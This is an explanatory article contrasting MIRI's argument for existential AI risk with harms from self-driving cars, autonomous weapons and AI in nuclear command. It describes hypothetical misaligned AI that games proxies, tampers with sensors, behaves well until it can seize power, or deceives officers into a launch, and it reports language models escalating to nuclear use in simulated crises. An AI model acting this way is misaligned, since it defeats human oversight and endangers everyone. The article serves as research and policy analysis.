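# Why advanced AI is argued to pose a different kind of danger from self-driving cars and weaponised robots

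## What contrast is being drawn, and who draws it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Several of the researchers who warn of it describe software that thinks far faster than people, builds its own factories, power plants and computers, and changes the planet until people can no longer live on it. They insist that this is not a larger version of the accidents and attacks people already associate with machines, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or an armed robot firing into a crowd. Critics reply that this scenario relies on doubtful assumptions, above all about the goals such software would have.

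Nate Hagens and Nate Soares discussed the distinction in November 2025, when Hagens interviewed Soares on The Great Simplification, his podcast about energy, ecology and the economy. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hagens was worried about people who lean on chatbots until their own thinking weakens, political polarisation, armies that hand decisions to language models, lost jobs and the demand for electricity. Soares was worried about extinction, which Hagens called a different class of problem. Soares said the other problems remain if AI development stops short of the dangerous level, and that he expects humanity to muddle through them.

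Soares described a danger that comes mainly from AIs transforming the world, rather than from a battle. He argued that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people can survive only a narrow range of transformations. He asked Hagens to imagine AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves, never sleep, and build their own infrastructure in pursuit of some end nobody wanted. His example came from AI companies' stated plans for automated factories that make robots, which then mine metals and build more factories and data centres. Hagens called this the Terminator pathway, after the films in which killer robots hunt people. Soares answered that the robots need no guns or glowing red eyes. They could simply mine and build, and people would lose out as other species have lost out to a competitor. In his version the weapons belong to people, and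 the machines might have to avoid the guns and take away the nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2023, when a listener objected that an AI without a body would depend on human helpers. He suggested imagining a civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns (a mathematician famous for quick thinking) running at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. Plenty of people would be willing to work for it, he argued, but it would find human hands far too slow. It would use people only until it had fast, reliable machinery of its own, and then would no longer need them.

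Not everyone who fears extinction from AI pictures it this way. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also describes an AI without a Terminator-like body, and compares humanity to the ants that die when a construction crew clears a site. But this AI's "fingers" are whatever electronic devices it can reach, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems, so existing weapons are again part of the danger. The best-known public warning, a widely signed sentence quoted in MIRI's *The Problem*, ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't say how it would happen.

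### The terms of the dispute

Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. Futurism's *What is AI?* gives driving a car and recognising faces as examples. Soares uses Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human player but cannot drive a car to the grocery store. General AI can do many kinds of mental work, including kinds nobody specifically built it for. ChatGPT loses to Stockfish at chess, as Soares pointed out, but might well beat it in a contest covering many kinds of task. Futurism reserves the term "general AI" for systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. The looser usage has the advantage of separating the range of tasks a system can do from whether it outperforms people at them.

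Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task, including science, engineering and strategy. No such system exists. A superintelligent system would design chips better than the best chip designers, plan military campaigns better than the best generals, and build the next AI better than AI researchers.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A car whose camera misses a cyclist is faulty but hardly misaligned, because it still has the intended goal of avoiding cyclists. A chatbot that was meant to help people but has learned to collect approving clicks instead is misaligned, even if every part of it works.

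An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. It would be one if people survived but permanently lost control of every important decision to machines. A war that killed fifty million people would not qualify if humanity recovered, because the loss would not be permanent.

A harm model is an account of how a danger turns into actual harm, covering the cause, the means and the victims. With a self-driving car, the cause might be software that misjudges a gap, the means a two-tonne car that keeps moving, and the victim a person killed in the road. In Soares's scenario, the cause is a system with goals nobody intended, the means are industrial facilities that it runs for itself, and the victims are everyone, because the environment they live in has changed.

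### What AI can do in December 2026

General AI in the loose sense exists, and at some tasks it is far ahead of people. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it working with Claude, the company's model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). AI does less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects,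 and held them to the standard they expect of people. The best two averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. That is well short of superintelligence. These uneven results also fit MIRI's expectation that AI will show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills as it improves, and never pause at a recognisable "human level".

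### The argument in five premises

The argument behind the contrast comes to this:

1. AI will think much faster than people, and in many copies at once.
2. It can act on the physical world, through human helpers to begin with and through machines later.
3. It can build its own infrastructure (mines, factories, power plants, laboratories and computers that it runs and can replace without human labour) and so stop needing people.
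4. A world rebuilt for its ends would not sustain human life.
5. Nobody could correct the failure afterwards.

These claims depend on one another. Hagens pointed out that an AI which wrecked the world economy might cut off its own electricity. An AI with its own infrastructure would avoid that problem, while one that still needed people to run its power plants would have a reason to keep them alive. If people could notice the failure, survive it and fix its cause, it would be a terrible but familiar kind of accident. Acting on the physical world is not distinctive by itself, since every self-driving car does it.

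All five assume that the system is misaligned. If it pursued ends people endorse, the same speed and the same factories would produce the abundance that AI's enthusiasts promise. A system that faithfully obeyed a handful of executives would be dangerous too, but Soares considers that a far better problem than the one he expects to face. The argument therefore depends heavily on the reasons for expecting a superintelligence to have the wrong ends.

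### Why MIRI expects misaligned systems

MIRI's case starts from the claim that developers "grow" AI rather than design it. They write a program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, the arithmetic that turns a model's input into its output. Soares said on The Great Simplification that the program repeatedly nudges each of about a trillion numbers up or down, for perhaps a year, in whichever direction makes the system slightly better at its training task. There is no line of code where somebody could insert a rule against harming people, because the code people wrote only does the adjusting. The model's behaviour comes from the numbers, which engineers cannot read well enough to explain why it made a given choice.

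Training of this kind rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, part of the online supplement to their book. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have acquired a liking for approving looks, for bright colours, or most likely for a mixture of many things. All of these fit its behaviour in training equally well, but they lead to different behaviour later, when the system is smarter or in a new situation.

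The main precedent MIRI offers is human evolution. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, but it instilled proxies for that target, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. People also invented birth control. The proxies stopped working once people became clever enough to change their surroundings. Another page of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives a present-day example in which the training data do not separate being helpful from getting the user to press "thumbs-up", and current models are learning to get the thumbs-up. Soares gives a grimmer example to show that a system can give the right answer about ethics and still act on something else. In long conversations, chatbots have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, although the same chatbots, when asked, say that one should never encourage suicide.

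This is also why Soares thinks the well-known paperclip story draws attention to the wrong problem. In the story, a company asks an AI for paperclips and it turns everything, including people, into paperclip factories. MIRI would class that as a problem of outer alignment, or choosing the right goal. It regards inner alignment, or getting any chosen goal into the system at all, as the more basic problem. MIRI thinks developers cannot yet reliably give an AI even the goal of making paperclips.

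Unintended drives would matter less in a system that didn't pursue any goal very hard. But MIRI argues that solving problems over long periods is practically the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, by which it means only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, not that it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win. Large projects in the real world require the same persistence, and customers will pay for it. MIRI reports that OpenAI's o1, which plans further ahead than its predecessors, also acts more tenaciously. For such a system, an attempt to switch it off or change its goal is another obstacle. Tests would not settle whether it is safe, because it may behave well only while it has no real chance of seizing power, and nobody can repeat the first occasion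 when it does.

It is unclear how strongly the evolutionary precedent supports the argument. It is a single case, and Soares advises care with it. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, has objected that selective breeding is the closer comparison, because breeders pick the traits they want, look at the results and pick again, which is how dogs came to differ from wolves. The chatbot cases are better evidence because they concern actual AI, but they establish only that training leaves behind drives nobody asked for. Someone could accept that and still doubt the rest of the argument. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* explains that, for the argument to hold, a system with such a mix of drives must also, at bottom, most want a world that is worthless by human standards, and must be in a position to get it.

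### Grace's objections, and the replies

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), doubts much of the rest. Grace thinks the danger is a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone concludes that it is overwhelmingly likely. MIRI's research leaders, by contrast, put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace's objections point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*.

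"Goal-directed" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, it describes a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Under a wide range of scoring rules, such a system has a reason to control everything, since almost any resource might help. But no physical system can carry out the computation. Real systems fall short of the ideal by varying amounts, and Grace suspects that useful ones may fall a long way short. For example, a household robot could be made of an enormous number of reflexes (if in the hallway, move north) that reliably tidy the house, with no tendency to look for new and strange ways to tidy it. If maximisers are destructive, customers have a reason to buy the robot with the reflexes, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen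 ways.

Jenner and Treutlein emphasise how hard the task is. Reflexes may be enough for driving from one place to another. To achieve something at which all of humanity has so far failed, such as preventing every disease, a system must find routes that nobody has thought of, and most of these will include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. An election, for example, is harder to win when the other party also has a powerful AI placing its advertisements. They admit that their sense of where the danger begins rests more on fuzzy intuitions than on calculation. At least one case now counts against their view. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis until November, and the proof took 17 million lines of formal argument without requiring anyone to mine resources or manipulate voters. But mathematics requires little interaction with the outside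 world, so the case is limited evidence about tasks like curing diseases.

Grace also asks how far off a system's values would have to be to cause disaster. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by someone else's values need not be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, would reduce the best possible future to a single fine moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators learn from many examples to produce faces very close to real ones. An AI that learned human values equally well might be perfectly safe.

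Part of this is provable. Let U be the score people would really give each outcome and V the score the system has learned, and suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε. The system picks outcome a, the best by V, when people would have been happiest with b, the best by U. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε,

so people lose at most 2ε. Jenner and Treutlein accept a bound of this kind and deny that the errors would be of this kind. They expect learned values that match human judgement in ordinary situations and are wildly wrong in a few others, and those are the places where a powerful optimiser would end up, because V is too high there. Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. Human raters would give that picture top marks, and more ratings of the same sort would not expose the mistake. The comparison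 with faces breaks down at the same spot. Copying faces from examples works well, but the image that a face detector scores highest of all is not a face, and for superhuman performance there are no examples to copy. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, that human concepts may well get tangled up in an AI's drives without adding up to a good set of drives.

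An AI with bad values might not attempt a takeover. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them does not get up to amass money for better training, and Grace sees limited commercial demand for AI that plans a century ahead. Taking over the universe would also require far too much effort and too many resources to be a sensible way to pursue most goals, including Grace's own pursuit of romance, even though it would help. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a horizon of a few years is enough if a takeover needs less than one. MIRI answers that energy, materials and freedom from interference serve nearly any goal, and that a superintelligence could simply take them. Both answers depend on the premises about AI's speed and its own infrastructure. If those premises are wrong, an AI may still have strange drives, but acting on them by force would be a bad plan.

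Grace's last objection applies the whole argument to corporations instead of AI. Corporations pursue goals persistently, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do far more than any single person. By the same reasoning, they should be about to end the world, but other people and institutions more or less contain the trouble they cause. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation consists of a fairly small number of people who agree only in part and must put great effort into coordinating, so it has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Grace anticipated this kind of answer, and asks only that the argument about AI then state explicitly which limits hold corporations back and why AI would escape them. The obvious candidate reasons are AI's speed, its ability to be copied and its independence from human labour.

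## How do self-driving cars and armed robots cause harm?

A self-driving car causes harm when it hits someone. Its software detects nearby objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labels each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, predicts where the object will go, and steers or brakes in response. The software repeats these steps many times a second, and an error in an early step leads to errors in later ones. For example, if it mistakes a pedestrian for a parked car, it will predict that she will stay still.

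### The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she wheeled a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive's report on the federal investigation, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. In between, the software kept changing its label for her, and each time it discarded the record of her steady movement across the road and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

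Those lost seconds mattered because the car had room to stop when it first detected Herzberg. It was more than 100 metres away, travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, and a hard stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about 26 metres from that speed. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was 23 metres away. Even with full braking, it would have hit her, but at roughly 15 mph instead of 39 mph. Uber had set the software to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to guard against false alarms, and to leave hard braking to the person in the driver's seat once a crash had become unavoidable.

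The driver was watching a video on a phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, Fortune (2019) reported, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, mainly blamed the driver's failure to watch the road, but its *Highway Accident Report* also lists Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

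On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after one, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise maintained that the robotaxi could not have avoided hitting her, but Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it could have. Either way, the software caused the dragging by following a rule meant for safety, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

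Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to the authorities. California suspended its licence for driverless cars on 24 October, according to the abridged investigation report published by the programmer Dan Luu. Two weeks later, the company recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that would keep them stationary after similar collisions (Krisher, 2023). Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

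### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has a far better record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Multiplied out, they come to roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
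|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |

The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human baseline comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts weight it towards the districts where the company's cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates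 by crash type to human benchmarks*.

The baseline includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people looking at their phones. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo does better than the traffic around it, which is easier than doing better than a sober and attentive driver. The analysts could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average driving over Waymo's whole distance would produce only about three deaths.

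The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) implies that Austin is an exception, although injury crashes there were 84% below the human rate by Waymo's own figures. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical of the comparison because data on autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

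### What keeps the harm small

A self-driving car can only hit what is in its path, and it usually stops when it does, so one error harms a few people at most. The car also belongs to a company that can be identified and located, and that holds a permit. In the United States, operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can press for a recall. In the Cruise case, one woman's injury led to a suspended licence and a recall of every car with the same fault within about five weeks.

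The weakness in this reassurance is that all the cars in a fleet run the same software. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so one driver misjudging a gap in Phoenix doesn't make anyone in Atlanta more likely to do the same. In December 2023, by contrast, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software mispredicted its path both times. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software.

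Average crash rates are a poor guide to the risk of many cars failing at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the fleet causes an average of 0.003 deaths a day, and the chance that every car fails on the same day is one in 10 to the power of 18,000. Now suppose the only danger is a faulty update that makes every car kill someone, and that the chance of this is one in a million each day. The average is still 0.003 deaths a day, but all 3,000 deaths happen on the same day, and until then the fleet has a perfect safety record.

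Milder versions of these large failures have happened. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what they should do. The staff could not keep up with the requests, and the cars blocked traffic. Standing still is a fairly safe way to fail, but a hijacker could make a car fail more dangerously. In 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

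If a hijacker seized 3,000 robotaxis and each killed two people before somebody stopped it, 6,000 people would die, which is nearly two months of ordinary road deaths in the United States. If the hijacker seized a hundred million ordinary cars and each killed one person, more people would die than in the Second World War by most estimates, but nearly 99% of humanity would survive. The operator's off switch may not work in such an attack, but the cars would still need roads, and people to charge or refuel them. Survivors could stay indoors, block the streets and wait for the cars to run out of power.

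### What counts as an autonomous weapon

With armed robots, somebody usually intends the harm. A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years working out which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defines such a weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons that destroy only objects and weapons for which a person has set the target description beforehand.

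The definition does not require much intelligence. It arguably covers an air-defence battery that fires by itself at anything approaching fast enough, and navies have used guns of that sort for decades. It excludes a drone that a pilot steers into a tank, however advanced the drone's electronics are.

These weapons can work as designed and kill the people their owners wanted dead, or they can pick the wrong target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen on their own side. The crews could have overruled the computer, but they had only seconds to do so and had been trained to trust it. Either way, the weapon uses an ordinary explosive, which harms whoever is near it.

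### The record in Libya and Ukraine

News reports have often named Libya as the place where a machine first killed a person autonomously. The source is a March 2021 report by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya about fighting a year earlier between the government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys, and gave as an example the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

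The panel documented Kargu-2s in Libya, and their manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous features. But the panel did not identify any particular strike as autonomous or anyone killed by an autonomous Kargu-2. STM later said that the drone does not attack until an operator gives the order. An autonomous killing in Libya is therefore only a reasonable guess.

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, though most of it concerns drones that are only partly autonomous. Both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so engineers developed software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to the image, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the signal is gone. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises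 the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack that used to take five to ten drones would then take one or two. A person still selects the target, so these drones do not meet the GGE's definition.

Some armed drones reportedly choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had found and attacked targets by itself on a small scale, but no independent source has confirmed this. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also say such weapons have struck independently in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) is less cautious and describes countries as already using weapons that select their own targets. Outsiders cannot easily verify these claims, because the wreckage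 can be identical whether the drone or its pilot chose the target, and the difference may be a single software setting.

### Mass killing by a few people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also warns about superintelligence, has a separate worry about these weapons. Killing large numbers of people with ordinary weapons takes many soldiers, who have to be recruited, paid and persuaded, and may refuse. Autonomous drones don't need pilots, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford. Russell concludes that small autonomous weapons will become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction, since their software could be programmed to look for people of a certain age, sex or uniform.

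In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said that a lethal quadcopter could be as small as a tin of shoe polish and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. A large container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone. That is about the size of a small tin, but it leaves no room for racks or a way to get all the drones out. A drone that small would also fly for only a few minutes. The figure of a million is best read as an upper limit, but even a tenth as many drones would be dangerous.

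Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, argued in 2017 that Russell's scenario was far-fetched. He said that governments have little reason to mass-produce tiny drones for massacres, that terrorists would struggle to make so many, and that defences could be as simple as netting. Russell and several colleagues replied that arms makers were already developing such weapons and that nobody can live permanently behind a net. The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Soldiers there hang nets over roads, but drones still cause a large share of the deaths. Cheap drones have been made by the million, but this took a national effort, which is harder to hide than a terrorist cell.

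Some governments see an advantage in autonomous weapons. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that they could significantly reduce the harm that fighting does to those the laws of war protect, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A more accurate weapon can spare bystanders if its owner wants it to, but Russell is concerned about owners who do not.

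### Accidental escalation

Autonomous weapons might also start or widen a war that nobody wanted. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9% in minutes, without any trader planning it, before most of the loss was recovered. If two countries' autonomous ships or aircraft were patrolling close together, one might treat a harmless manoeuvre as an attack and fire, and the other would fire back before an officer on either side understood what was happening. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but rival armed forces have no shared authority that can halt the fighting.

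The evidence is thin, partly because no such incident has occurred. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. A wargame depends heavily on its rules and players, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is. If escalation led to a war between major powers, the worst outcome would come from the use of nuclear weapons.

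### What autonomous weapons still need from people

An autonomous drone needs no pilot, but it still depends on people. Someone must own it, choose what it should attack, take it within range, release it, and replace it once it has exploded or run out of power. Ukraine reported making about 2.2 million drones in 2024, which required factory workers, imported motors and an electricity grid. At that rate, making one drone for each person now alive would take more than 3,000 years. Production can grow, but as long as people do the work, it needs their consent, and the owners and their families are among the possible victims. If a general AI directed the weapons and also ran the factories, it would not depend on people in this way.

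Because autonomous weapons depend on people, an army facing a swarm can also bomb the factory, cut off the supply of chips or kill the commander who gives the orders. A government can trace components to a seller and prosecute the buyer. These measures may come too late for the people a swarm has already killed, and a state can protect its own factories well. But because some person or government is behind each attack, autonomous weapons are roughly the same kind of danger as earlier weapons.

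### The Geneva decision

The laws of war already apply to these weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS repeats these duties and places them on states and individuals, "not on machines". Under the draft, people should keep control by limiting the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, preventing it from significantly changing its own mission, and being able to deactivate it in time. Each measure addresses one of the worries above. For example, limiting the number of attacks would constrain Russell's swarm, and being able to deactivate a weapon would help to stop an accidental exchange of fire.

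The experts agreed on a final text on 4 September 2026. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the words about human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

On 21 November the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the following two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects the work to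 settle which weapons the law forbids and which it should regulate.

The countries did not decide whether the result will be binding. About 100 of them wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). They also did not settle what to do about weapons aimed at people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any country can block the final text in 2028. Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to consider a separate process, which would let willing countries go ahead but might leave out those that make the most advanced weapons.

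## Why is seizing nuclear weapons not treated as the main danger?

Soares said on The Great Simplification that a rogue superintelligence would be more lethal than nuclear weapons, but he does not expect it to attack with them, as the military computer Skynet does in the Terminator films. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, so an AI trying to kill people would not have to build its own weapons. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and it would wreck the power stations and chip factories that the AI depends on. This argument applies only to a capable AI that needs to keep running. Much simpler systems could still help to start a nuclear war by mistake.

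### How a launch decision works

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radar then tracks the missile. Officers judge whether the attack is real and call the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president confirms his or her identity with a code and picks from prepared options. The military sends a coded order to crews in submarines, bombers or underground launch centres, who check that it is genuine before they fire. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from near the coast, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide. Other countries have different procedures, many of them secret.

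AI could contribute to a nuclear launch by giving people bad warnings or advice. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would start with so few missiles and reported a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. The World Economic Forum (2018) described work by RAND researchers who were less worried about killer robots than about computers leading people into devastating decisions. Better software might raise fewer false alarms, but officers might then be less willing to doubt its warnings.

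A government could also give a machine the authority to launch. A government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders might hope to deter one with automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, it could pass on a launch order after a nuclear attack had destroyed the leadership, but still needed a few officers in a bunker to act. Removing those officers would make retaliation more certain, but nobody could then judge an alarm to be false, as Petrov did.

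Finally, an AI could take control of the weapons against their owners' wishes. This would be hard to do by hacking alone, since governments keep launch systems largely separate from the internet and require several people to act together. It might be easier to deceive those people into launching a missile, for example by faking an attack or imitating a commander's voice.

### What governments have promised

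On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some version of this promise.

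Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, agreeing in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Two months earlier, two Democrats in Congress had asked Trump to seek a narrower promise from Xi about nuclear launches. Their letter said that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*).

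The nuclear promises address whether an AI is given authority, but they do not prevent it from interpreting satellite data or drafting the president's options. "Human control" could mean a person with four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. The promises are also hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot easily tell what software a rival uses in its command bunkers.

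New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree about AI in nuclear systems than about other nuclear or AI issues.

### What the crisis simulations found

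Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All the models escalated early on, sometimes abruptly, even when the game began in peace.

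GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, ended one explanation for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of its actions, compared with zero to 0.21% for the four models that had been through safety training.

Those models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones in a more detailed game. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower against the other models and against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

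At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
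| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident, included in the rules to represent errors and unauthorised acts, escalated it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

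The rules of the game partly explain these results. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that was losing near the deadline therefore had a strong reason to escalate, and it had no population or power grid of its own to lose.

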